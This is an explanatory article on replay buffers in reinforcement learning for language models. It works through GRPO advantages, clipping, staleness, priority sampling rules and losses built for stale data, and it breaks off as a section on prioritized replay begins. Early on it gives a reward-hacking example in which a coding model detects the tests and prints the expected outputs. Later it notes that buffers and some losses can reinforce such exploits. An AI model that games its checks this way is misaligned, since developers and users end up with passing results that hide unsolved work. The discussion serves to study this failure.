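# Replay buffers in reinforcement learning for language models: how the rules for storing, sampling and discarding answers shape what the model learns

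## How language models are trained on their own scored answers, and why old answers are reused

A replay buffer stores past experience so that a learning system can train on it again. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) now rely on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and since about 2025 some researchers have added replay buffers to it. For a language model, the stored experience consists of answers that earlier versions of the model generated, each with a score. The buffer's rules determine which answers the model trains on more than once, and therefore which habits training strengthens.

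### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It is then usually trained to imitate curated examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning comes after that. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, a 2022 system from OpenAI.

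Each round of training begins with a prompt, such as a competition math problem. The current model generates several answers, and a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. A complete answer together with its reward is called a rollout. When the model works as an agent that searches the web or runs code, the rollout includes the whole episode, along with the tools' output. An update algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

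The grader can be a verifier, which is a program that compares a math answer with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. It can also be a reward model, a second neural network trained on human or AI comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Some developers instead prompt another language model to act as judge. In most setups, the grader gives the whole answer a single score without indicating which steps contributed to it, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation that reaches the same final answer.

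That makes reward hacking possible, in which a model gets a high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that detects the tests and prints the expected outputs. The program passes the tests and earns a high reward, so the update strengthens that behavior just as it would if the program solved the problem.

### Advantages, ratios and clipping

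Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its older relative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically as large as the language model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that memory by comparing answers to the same prompt with one another. The set of answers to one prompt is a group, and the advantage of answer i measures how far its reward r_i lies above or below the group's average:

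A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model generates four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Scoring right and wrong answers as +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because the division cancels the wider gap between the rewards.

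If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened in more than half of the groups when Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small models on math problems in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. Only 34 percent of groups had mixed rewards for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 49 percent for one with 4 billion.

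The other ingredient is the importance ratio. For each token, it is the probability that the current model gives the token, divided by the probability that the generating model gave it. Call it w. It equals 1 at the moment of generation and drifts away from 1 as updates change the model. GRPO adjusts the weights to raise this quantity:

J = average over answers and their tokens of min( w × A , clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

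The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common setting is ε = 0.2, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the model gave one token from the correct answer above, where A = 1.73, a probability of 0.50 when generating it. After one update the probability is 0.55, so the ratio w is 1.1. Both terms are about 1.9, and raising the token's probability further would still raise J. After more updates the probability reaches 0.70 and w = 1.4. The first term is now 2.42 and the clipped term is 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, which no longer depends on the token's probability, so the token stops contributing to the update. In a wrong answer, training lowers a token's probability instead, and the token stops contributing once w falls below 0.8. The same limits apply to stored answers, but their ratios may already be outside the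 range of 0.8 to 1.2 before the update begins.

### Fresh data and stale data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A language model's actions are its next tokens, so the policy is the model itself. On-policy training uses only data from the current policy and discards that data after the update. Off-policy training uses data from another policy, such as an earlier version of the same model.

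Yang and colleagues count PPO and GRPO as on-policy, although both use importance ratios, because the ratio there corrects only for the slight drift within a single round. With replay, the ratio has to correct for a larger mismatch between the old policy and the new. In principle it can correct for any mismatch by giving more weight to answers that the current model would produce more often than the old one. In practice the correction gets noisier as the two policies diverge. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a few rollouts acquire very large ratios, dominate the estimated update and destabilize training.

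The usual measure of this gap is staleness, the difference between the model now in training and the version that generated a rollout. Researchers mostly count it in training steps. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, tested its effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They varied k, the maximum age of a rollout in updates, and kept the rest of the configuration fixed. Larger values of k slowed learning over the first 400 steps, most clearly at k = 8, though this slower start does not necessarily mean a worse final model.

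### Why anyone would reuse an old answer

Old answers are reused mainly because new ones are slow to generate. A model produces an answer one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at around 80 percent of total training time, and higher still for agents that take many turns with tools. Answers also vary widely in length, so processors that finish early wait for the longest answers, and training processors wait for a full batch. In the paper's measurements on a 4-billion-parameter model, idle time took up as much as 60 percent of a training iteration.

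Yoo and colleagues point out that standard GRPO discards each rollout after a single update. They consider this especially wasteful when the rollout is a rare correct answer in a group of failures.

Yang and colleagues call rollouts relatively cheap, which is compatible with the 80 percent figure because the two claims rest on different comparisons. Generating text takes only computation, whereas classical reinforcement learning often required interaction with an outside environment, which used far more resources. Within the training of a language model, generation still uses the largest share of resources. Agents that use tools must also interact with an outside environment, and its delays are hard to predict. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off between the noise that staleness adds, the diversity of the samples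 and the computation needed for generation. It shows that strictly on-policy sampling is suboptimal when generation requires a lot of computation.

### Where replay came from

Lin (1992) named experience replay in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin's agent had to survive in a simulated world with food, obstacles and moving enemies. Each experience consisted of a state, an action, the resulting state and the reward. The basic learning algorithms of the time used each experience once and discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. Lin therefore had the agent remember its experiences and present them to the learning algorithm repeatedly, as if they were happening again.

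The same paper contains most of the warnings that language-model researchers now repeat. Old experiences help only while the laws of the environment stay the same. Lin replayed only recent experiences and skipped any whose action the current policy would choose with a probability below some threshold. A threshold of 0.2 worked best for one of the two algorithms. The other did about equally well with any threshold from 0.001 to 0.1, but badly with none. Lin also warned against replaying an experience as often as possible. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80 percent of the time, an agent that escapes the penalty once and trains on that single episode over and over will come to treat the action as harmless.

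Replay became widely known through video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network on seven Atari games from the raw screen image, and it beat all previous methods on six of them. Their replay memory held the last N transitions and drew from them uniformly at random. They argued that replay allowed each transition to be used in many updates, that random draws broke up the strong similarity between consecutive frames, and that mixing in past behavior damped a feedback loop in on-policy learning. In that loop, a network that currently favors moving left gets nearly all its new data from the left side of the screen and may get stuck there. When the team later switched replay off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 version of the work.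 Mnih and colleagues also noted in 2013 that uniform draws give every transition equal importance, a limitation that prioritized experience replay later addressed.

This success does not automatically carry over to language models. The Atari system estimated the value of each action with Q-learning, which can learn from data collected by any policy. GRPO updates the policy directly and needs importance ratios to correct for data collected by an earlier policy. Yoo and colleagues add that a language model changes quickly with each update, so a stored rollout goes stale within a few steps.

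### Five choices every buffer makes

A buffer's designer must decide what to admit, what unit to store, how to draw items, how to mix them with fresh data and when to remove them. DeepMind's storage system Reverb, which Cassirer, Barth-Maron and colleagues describe in *Reverb* (2021), handles several of these decisions with interchangeable components. One component selects items for training, and another selects items for removal when the store is full. The user sets the capacity and can limit how many times training may draw an item. A rate limiter keeps the ratio of items drawn to items inserted near a target by blocking whichever process gets ahead. For speed, the selecting components do not read an item's content and use only bookkeeping such as insertion order and a priority number. Such a buffer cannot distinguish a hacked answer from an honest one unless another part of the system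 has already given them different priorities.

The first step in deciding which of a language model's answers to store is often to remove groups in which every answer got the same reward. The unit of storage also matters. A buffer that stores whole groups keeps the comparison used to compute the advantages, while one that stores single answers can reuse an unusual answer without the rest of its group. A buffer can also store only prompts. The current model then generates new answers each time, which keeps the data on-policy but saves no generation for those prompts. For agents, the natural unit is the episode. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) store the prompt, every turn of the model and every response from the environment, along with the reward, the collection step and the original token probabilities. Each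 entry's priority shrinks with age, and a full buffer discards the entry with the lowest priority.

The table compares the Atari memory with two recent designs for language models.

| Choice | Mnih and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Every transition | Rollouts from groups with mixed rewards | Every rollout, in their experiments |
| Unit | One step of play | One rollout | One rollout |
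| How items are drawn | Uniformly at random | More often when the advantage is large, positive or negative | At random |
| Mixing with fresh data | No separate fresh share | All fresh rollouts, plus half as many replayed ones | Replayed share varies, up to a cap |
| Removal | Oldest first, at capacity | After 10 training steps | Beyond a set staleness limit |

Together these choices determine a rollout's exposure, the number of times training uses it, counting the first use. Yoo and colleagues draw one stored rollout for every two fresh ones that survive the filter, so average exposure settles at about 1.5. Exposure varies widely around that average because their drawing rule favors rollouts with large advantages, so some are reused several times during their ten steps in the buffer and many are never reused.

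### Asynchronous training already uses old data

Many systems train on slightly old answers even without replay. In synchronous training, generation and updating alternate, so each update has to wait for the slowest answer. In asynchronous training, the two run at the same time on separate processors. The trainer uses whatever answers are ready, which came from a version of the model that is some updates behind. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) lists several variants, including systems that load new weights while an answer is being generated and systems that stop a long answer partway and continue it later. A single answer can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model.

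Asynchronous training uses each rollout late but normally only once, while replay reuses rollouts. Staleness is a problem in both, so methods for controlling it in one are relevant to the other.

Li and colleagues measure an answer's staleness as the average lag over its tokens, and they separate the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits in a pool. Suppose version 10 of the model generates the first half of an answer, version 12 generates the second half, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. The two halves are 5 and 3 updates behind, for an average of 4. Generation accounts for 1 of these and waiting for 3. Waiting is the avoidable part, because when generation outpaces training, finished answers pile up and grow older without making the trainer any faster.

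PACE discards surplus answers. If 150 answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third, and it smooths this fraction over time. Rejecting the oldest answers would penalize long ones, which tend to belong to harder problems, and would shift training toward easy problems. When PACE measures an answer's age, it counts waiting time in full but discounts generation lag if the updated model still gives the early part of the answer about the same probability as before. On math problems, PACE raised average accuracy by 18.7 percent over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same wall-clock time, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1 percent less GPU time.

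ReFlow starts from the opposite situation, a trainer short of new answers, and fills the gap with recent rollouts that it has already used. Tian and colleagues found that doing this naively backfires: reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's samples slowed learning and left the final model worse. Their system has two dials instead. A cap σ limits the share of replayed rollouts in a batch, and a weight τ shrinks their part in the update. If λ is the actual replayed share, the influence of replay on the update is

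α = τλ / (1 − λ + τλ)

With half the batch replayed and τ = 0.5, replay accounts for a third of the update. A simple model of the error shows why a small dose may help. Let v_F and v_R be the variances of the update estimates from unused and replayed data, and let Δ be the bias that staleness introduces. The expected squared error is then at most

(1 − α)² v_F + α² (v_R + Δ²)

If v_F, v_R and Δ² all equal 1, the bound is 1 without replay, 0.75 when replay has half the influence and 0.67 when it has a third. Averaging in a second noisy estimate cancels some of the noise, and when replay has little influence, this reduction outweighs the added bias. The derivation assumes that unused data gives an unbiased estimate, which is optimistic for an asynchronous system, where unused answers are often stale too.

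In experiments on up to 128 GPUs, ReFlow raised training throughput by as much as 2.06 times over existing systems, with comparable or better model performance. ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training as demand shifts, so the gain cannot be attributed to replay alone.

### How common replay is in 2026

Replay is still uncommon in reinforcement learning for language models. Yang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the field is overwhelmingly on-policy, and Tian and colleagues wrote in October that existing frameworks use each rollout only once. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to a prevailing belief that good performance requires fresh data. They report that a well-designed buffer can drastically reduce the computation used to generate answers without harming the final model.

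Even so, replay has attracted considerable research interest. The survey tabulates six replay methods for language models, with quite different rules for when to use the buffer. One of them, ARPO, inserts a stored successful answer only when every fresh answer to a task has failed. Yoo and colleagues name a dozen related methods, several from 2026.

Developers' published accounts only partly show how they train their models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fully asynchronous training for agents. The system records which version of the model generated each token and calls a token fresh if its staleness is within a limit. It judges a rollout by its share of fresh tokens, so that a long, compute-intensive episode is not rejected because of one old token. None of the five components the report lists for this design is a store of rollouts for repeated use. Researchers at Alibaba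 worked on ReFlow, and researchers at ByteDance worked on PACE. Their papers show that both companies are studying how to use older rollouts, but these experimental systems are weak evidence of how either company trains the models it releases.

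## How much a stored answer pushes the model

Replay lets training use a stored answer several times, and some uses affect the model more than others. In GRPO, the strength of each use depends on the answer's advantage and on how much the model has changed since generating it. The sum of these strengths is a measure of the answer's total influence on the model before it leaves the buffer.

### Adding up the uses

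An update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the objective fastest. For each token, the GRPO objective contains the product w × A, where w is the token's importance ratio and A is the answer's advantage. The denominator of w is the generating model's probability for the token, which is fixed, so training can change only the numerator, the current model's probability. The gradient of w × A is therefore w × A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Each time a stored answer is used, it pushes each token's log-probability with a strength of w × A, or zero where clipping makes the objective flat.

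Let f(w) stand for the factor that multiplies A. In GRPO it is w or zero, and losses designed for stale data give it other forms. If training uses a rollout N times, and one of its tokens has the ratios w_1 to w_N at those uses, the total push on that token is

total push = A × ( f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_N) )

Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and training uses it three times. On the first use, a token's ratio is 1 and the push is 2.65. On the second, the ratio is 1.1 and the push is 2.91. On the third, the ratio is 1.4, which is above the clipping limit of 1.2, so the push is zero. The total push is 5.56. If the ratios stay close to 1, the total is roughly N × A, the exposure times the advantage.

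The advantage is outside the brackets because buffers commonly keep it fixed. Yoo and colleagues keep the value from the step when the model generated the rollout, since recomputing it would require generating a new group of answers. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) also stores the advantages and the original token probabilities and never changes them. A fixed advantage can become outdated. If the model's success rate on a prompt has risen from one in eight to one in two, a new correct answer gets an advantage of 1, while the stored one keeps its advantage of 2.65.

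*RLEP* (2025) describes an exception. Its buffer holds correct answers from earlier training runs. The method adds some of them to each new group and computes the advantages over the enlarged group. If one of eight new answers is correct and two stored answers are added, three of the ten answers are correct, and each of those three has an advantage of 1.53.

The push measures how strongly a stored answer drives a probability up or down. How much the probability changes also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the other answers in the batch. The push is most useful for comparing answers in the same batch.

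### Why rare successes weigh most

Many graders for math and code return only right or wrong. Let p be the share of correct answers in a group, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

advantage of a success = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

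| Correct answers in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. A lone success in a group of G answers has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.94 for a group of 64. A lone failure has an advantage of −√(G − 1).

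The positive and negative advantages in a group always sum to zero. In the top row of the table, the one success has an advantage of +2.65, and the seven failures have −0.38 each, which add up to −2.65 before rounding. In general, the positive advantages and the negative advantages each have a total size of G × √(p(1 − p)).

### A group of eight under four drawing rules

Suppose that every group in the buffer has eight answers, exactly one of them a success. Training uses each answer once when it is fresh, then replays half as many answers as it generated, which is the replay ratio Yoo and colleagues chose. There are then four replay draws for every group of eight, and the sampling rule determines how those draws are split between successes and failures.

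With uniform drawing, each answer gets half a draw on average, for a total exposure of 1.5.

Yoo and colleagues instead draw each answer with probability proportional to its absolute advantage raised to the power 0.5. The success has a priority of √2.65 = 1.63 and each failure √0.38 = 0.61, so the group's priorities add up to 5.93. On average, the success is drawn 4 × 1.63/5.93 = 1.10 times and each failure 0.41 times. Including the fresh use, the model trains on the success 2.10 times and on each failure 1.41 times.

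The priority can also be the size of the reward, which Yoo and colleagues identify as the signal in the method of Ma and colleagues. That method also lowers priorities with age, which this example leaves out. If a failure earns 0, its priority is zero and the success gets all four draws, for an exposure of 5. If a failure earns −1 and a success +1, both rewards have size 1, so the draws are uniform.

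| Priority | Uses of the success | Uses of each failure | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Absolute advantage, power 0.5 | 2.10 | 1.41 | 5.55 | 3.74 |
| Reward size, rewards 0 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 13.23 | 2.65 |
| Reward size, rewards −1 and +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

Each weight is the sum, over the group, of each answer's number of uses times its advantage, with all importance ratios equal to 1. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but when sampling priority depends on reward size, it reduces the successful answer's exposure from 5 to 1.5.

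These averages depend on all groups being alike. If half the groups have one success and the other half have four, the absolute-advantage rule uses each lone success 1.93 times on average, each failure beside it 1.35 times, and each answer in a four-success group 1.57 times. The lone successes are still the individual answers used most often, but the four-success groups receive more draws in total.

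### When positive and negative weight no longer cancel

When answers in a group are used different numbers of times, their positive and negative advantages no longer cancel. In the example, the absolute-advantage rule leaves a surplus of +1.81, and the reward-size rule with rewards of 0 and 1 leaves +10.58. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that drawing rollouts individually breaks the centering within the group, but they don't correct it because their buffer is meant to favor rollouts with large advantages.

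The direction of the surplus depends on the rule. The absolute-advantage rule favors whichever outcome is rare, so in a group with seven successes and one failure it replays the failure most, and the surplus is −1.81. A reward-size rule with rewards of 0 and 1 replays only successes, whether they are rare or common, and leaves a surplus of +1.51 if all groups have this mix.

A surplus of this sort would do little harm if the model were training on its own current answers, because adding the same constant to every advantage would leave the expected update unchanged. Raising the log-probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect. Stored answers follow an older model's frequencies, so the constant does change the expected update, and a positive surplus pulls the current model toward the answers in the buffer. In the reward-size example, the four extra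 uses of the success amount to supervised training on that one answer, with a weight of 2.65 each time.

Researchers disagree about how much weight successes should have. *ASymPO* (2026) treats the cancellation as a stabilizer and links losing it to unstable training. It also shows that using answers equally often is not enough to preserve the cancellation, because the loss on an answer depends on its log-probability under the current model. Once that model has changed, successes and failures can contribute unequal amounts even when their advantages sum to zero. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that answers with negative advantages dominate the update when training uses stale data, and that they suppress useful behavior. Giving successes some extra weight might offset this, but neither paper tests replay rules like those in the table.

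In the closest measurement, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) varied the effective share of positive examples while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school math problems. Accuracy was highest when successes had 10 to 20 percent of the weight, and it fell markedly when they had more than half. GRPO gives successes exactly half the weight when every answer is used equally often. In the group of eight, the absolute-advantage rule raises their share to 60 percent and the reward-size rule raises it to 83 percent. The paper's best share may not apply to GRPO, because its loss is different and reduces the weight of failures the model has already become less likely to produce.

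Storing and sampling whole groups prevents some answers in a group from being used more often than others. Park and Chang replay only full groups for this reason, but this means they also replay seven common failures for each rare success.

### Which old rollouts still move the model

The calculations so far assumed importance ratios near 1. For older rollouts, clipping can remove the push, but only when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026, *Prosperity before Collapse*). This is because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

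| | Ratio far below 1: the model now gives the token less often | Ratio far above 1: the model now gives the token more often |
|---|---|---|
| Success (A > 0) | Push continues, but weakly | No push |
| Failure (A < 0) | No push | Push continues, and strongly |

A token from a success gets no further push once its ratio passes 1.2. If a token from the success in the group of eight has instead fallen in probability from 0.50 to 0.05, its ratio is 0.1. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so the push is 0.1 × 2.65 ≈ 0.26, a tenth of its original strength.

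The pattern reverses for a failure. A token whose probability has dropped from 0.50 to 0.05 gets no further push. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.50 has a ratio of 5, and the push against it is 5 × 0.38 ≈ 1.89, five times as strong as when the answer was fresh. This push would keep growing with the ratio, so Yoo and colleagues use a common safeguard that flattens the objective for failures once the ratio passes 10. They also set the upper limit for successes at 1.28, which leaves more room for a token's probability to rise.

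An old success therefore stops affecting training once the model has become sufficiently more likely to produce it, and an old failure stops once the model has become sufficiently less likely to produce it. The rollouts that still have an effect are successes that have become less likely and failures that have become more likely. Among these successes, the effect is weakest for those whose probability has fallen the most.

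Clipping affects few tokens, but they tend to be important ones. When Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on data at least 256 updates old, it clipped 1.22 percent of tokens over the run, compared with 0.05 percent on nearly fresh data. Among 90 million tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, those with ratios far from 1 were mostly ones where the model had been unsure what to write next. The words GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which open or connect steps of reasoning.

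### Small changes per token, large changes per answer

Yoo and colleagues and Park and Chang both apply GRPO with a separate ratio for each token. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 0.9, the ratio for the answer is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The current model is then roughly 38,000 times less likely than the generating model to give this exact answer. Clipping still has no effect, because each token's ratio is well inside the range of 0.8 to 1.2.

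In longer answers, even smaller changes per token can make the whole answer much less likely. A ratio of 0.995 per token multiplies to about 0.00004 over an answer of 2,000 tokens. Yoo and colleagues found that GRPO clipped fewer than 1 percent of the ratios on replayed rollouts, even when the buffer kept them for 60 steps. This low clipping rate shows that few individual token probabilities had changed much, but the current model could still have become much less likely to produce the stored answers.

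How strongly GRPO pushes on a stored answer depends on how the change in the answer's probability is spread across its tokens. Suppose a successful answer is now 0.00003 times as likely as when it was stored. If the change is spread evenly over 100 tokens, GRPO still pushes each of them with 90 percent of the original strength. If one decisive token accounts for the whole change, GRPO pushes the other 99 at full strength and the decisive one hardly at all. Replay can then reinforce the text around a step the model rarely takes now, without restoring the step itself.

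GRPO can keep pushing down a failed answer after the model has practically stopped giving it. If small changes in the probabilities of all its tokens have made the answer 0.00003 times as likely as when it was stored, GRPO still pushes it down at 90 percent strength. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces GRPO's failure on very stale data to negative-advantage answers, specifically to drift in their later tokens.

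In theory, the correction for a token should be the product of its own ratio and the ratios of all the tokens before it, because the current model has to produce those tokens to reach the same point. If every ratio is 0.9, the product falls to 0.005 by the fiftieth token. The full product is very noisy, however, because a few high ratios can make it enormous. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) bases its method, MinPRO, on the ratio for the text up to each token. In its most off-policy test on a model with 8 billion parameters, MinPRO scored 1.4 points higher on average than M2PO, the method of Zheng and colleagues.

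The average log-ratio can also be zero when token probabilities have changed. If half of an answer's tokens have a log-ratio of +0.2 and half have −0.2, the average is zero, although every token's probability has changed by about a fifth. Park and Chang therefore average the squares of the log-ratios, which cannot cancel. In this example, the average of the squares is 0.04.

### Losses designed for stale data

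Developers can limit the age of the data or change the loss so that old data does less damage. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* lists five ways to change the loss, including tapered off-policy REINFORCE and M2PO. These two and a third method, AsymRE, illustrate the main choices.

**AsymRE** drops the importance ratio, so the factor f is always 1, however old the answer. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues start from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the answer's reward minus a baseline. To keep training stable, they set the baseline slightly below the group's average reward. Their intuition is that a model learns less from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

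The recommended shift is about −0.1 when rewards are −1 and +1. In the group of eight, the average reward is −0.75, so without the shift the success has a weight of 1.75 and each failure −0.25. The shift changes these weights to 1.85 and −0.15, which hardly affects the success but cuts the weight of each failure by 40 percent. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that the shift is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the older model's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also interprets it as a restraint that keeps the model close to the stored data. The model imitates wrong answers too. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so training reinforces them unless a filter removes the group.

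Arnal and colleagues prove what happens when training on a fixed set of answers continues indefinitely, for a simple model that stores a separate number for each answer. Let μ(y) be the older model's probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and V the baseline. If V is below the older model's average reward V_μ, the final probability of y is

π(y) = max( μ(y) × (r(y) − V) − τ , 0 ) / (V_μ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the older model gives one correct answer 20 percent of the time, a different correct answer 30 percent of the time and a wrong answer the other 50 percent. With rewards of 1 and 0, V_μ is 0.5. A baseline of 0 leads to final probabilities of 40, 60 and 0 percent. A baseline of 0.4 leads to 20, 80 and 0 percent, and at 0.45 only the more common correct answer survives. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, training typically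 leaves a single answer.

This boundary can be sharp. Arnal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition math, updating the model that generated the data only every 250 steps. All seven runs without a shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training stable. In this setting, AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, although the researchers say that definitive conclusions need more testing.

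**Tapered off-policy REINFORCE** (TOPR) gives every success a factor of 1, regardless of its current probability. A failure's factor is the ratio for the whole answer, capped at 1. If the current model is 0.00003 times as likely to give a stored failure as the model that generated it, that failure has almost no push, even if the ratio for each token is 0.9.

Le Roux and colleagues explain that failures need this treatment because, with a fixed factor of 1 and no lowered baseline, training can keep improving its objective without limit by making a stored failure less likely. In their experiments, the model trained with plain REINFORCE improved at first but later produced mostly malformed answers. Training on successes alone was stable but produced a less accurate model than TOPR did.

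The TOPR paper reports that training works best when failures carry a large share of the weight, whereas Arnal and colleagues, who introduced AsymRE, recommend reducing the weight of failures. The difference between the two losses may explain this. In TOPR, a failed answer pushes the model less as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so a large number of failures does little harm. In AsymRE, the push does not shrink in this way, and only the lowered baseline limits it.

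**M2PO**, from Zheng and colleagues, keeps the ratio for each token but replaces the clipping rule. It averages the squared log-ratios, over the batch, of only the tokens that GRPO might clip. M2PO then removes the most extreme tokens one at a time until the average is at most 0.04. An average of 0.04 corresponds to typical ratios of about 0.82 and 1.22, close to the usual clipping limits. Because the limit applies to the batch average, a single token's ratio can be much larger. If 99 in every 100 of these tokens have a ratio of 1, the remaining one can reach 7.4 before M2PO removes anything.

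Zheng and colleagues were motivated by a test in which they removed clipping entirely. With data 256 updates old, the model at first learned better without clipping than with it, and sometimes did as well as a model trained on nearly fresh data, but its training then collapsed. They concluded that the stale answers still contained enough information to learn from and that clipping discarded too much of it. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over eight math benchmarks.

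| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

These results concern old data, not repeated data. Zheng and colleagues hold each rollout in a buffer for 256 updates, then use it once. Le Roux and colleagues make a single pass over each set of answers, and Arnal and colleagues leave repeated passes over the same samples to future work. None of the three groups measures how its loss behaves when a priority rule selects the same rollout repeatedly.

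### When an abandoned behavior can return

A model may stop using a good method, for example because other updates pushed it toward a shorter one. Whether a stored successful answer can bring the method back depends mainly on the factor the loss applies to answers that the current model is unlikely to produce.

| Loss | Factor for a success the model has abandoned | Factor for a failure the model has abandoned |
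|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token's ratio | Zero for tokens below the clipping limit |
| M2PO | Each token's ratio | Each token's ratio, or zero for extreme tokens |
| TOPR | 1 | The answer's ratio, close to zero |
| AsymRE | 1 | 1, with a lowered baseline |

M2PO is no better than GRPO at re-teaching a correct answer that the model has become less likely to give. Neither method clips the tokens in such an answer, and both multiply the update by the low probability ratio. M2PO improves on GRPO only for tokens that GRPO would clip.

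Suppose the decisive token of a solution method has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability. Assume that one use with a factor of 1 raises its log-probability by 0.1, and that nothing else in training opposes the change. With a fixed factor of 1, as in TOPR or AsymRE, the token needs roughly 46 uses to regain its old probability. If the factor is instead the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one, it starts at 0.01, so the first use raises the log-probability by only 0.001 and recovery takes roughly 990 uses. Each stored answer is used only 1.5 times on average, so no single answer can supply that many uses. The method returns only if many stored answers contain the same step and are still in the buffer, which depends on the buffer's age limit.

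In AsymRE's simplified setting, the final policy does not depend on the starting policy as long as the baseline is below the older model's average reward. If the current model has almost eliminated the 20-percent answer from the example above, training with a baseline of 0.4 still restores it to 20 percent. With a baseline of 0.45, the answer disappears even if the current model uses it often. A baseline at or above the average reward makes the final policy depend on the starting policy or leaves the final policy with very few answers. The formula behind these results shows only the direction of the effect for a language model, which shares its weights across all prompts and trains for a limited time.

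Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with a version that also multiplies successes by the answer's ratio, capped at 1. When successes had little weight in the data, training lowered the probability of most stored answers, including the correct ones, and only TOPR recovered. When successes had plenty of weight, the two performed almost identically, though the other version reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

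Training can still be unstable when successes get a factor of 1. When Zheng and colleagues ran TOPR on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with data 256 updates old, training broke down early. The factor also applies to every answer that the grader scored as correct, so the loss can bring back exploits as well as methods that the model had stopped using.

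## Rules that decide which stored answers and problems are drawn

The drawing rule selects which stored answers training uses, and the loss then determines how they change the model. Most rules other than uniform drawing give each stored item a priority, and many adapt a method that DeepMind researchers developed for Atari games.

### Prioritized experience replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) builds on a later version of Mnih and colleagues' Atari system, the deep Q-network (DQN). Its memory held the last million transitions. The system drew from them uniformly and replayed each one eight times on average, regardless of how much the network could still learn from it.

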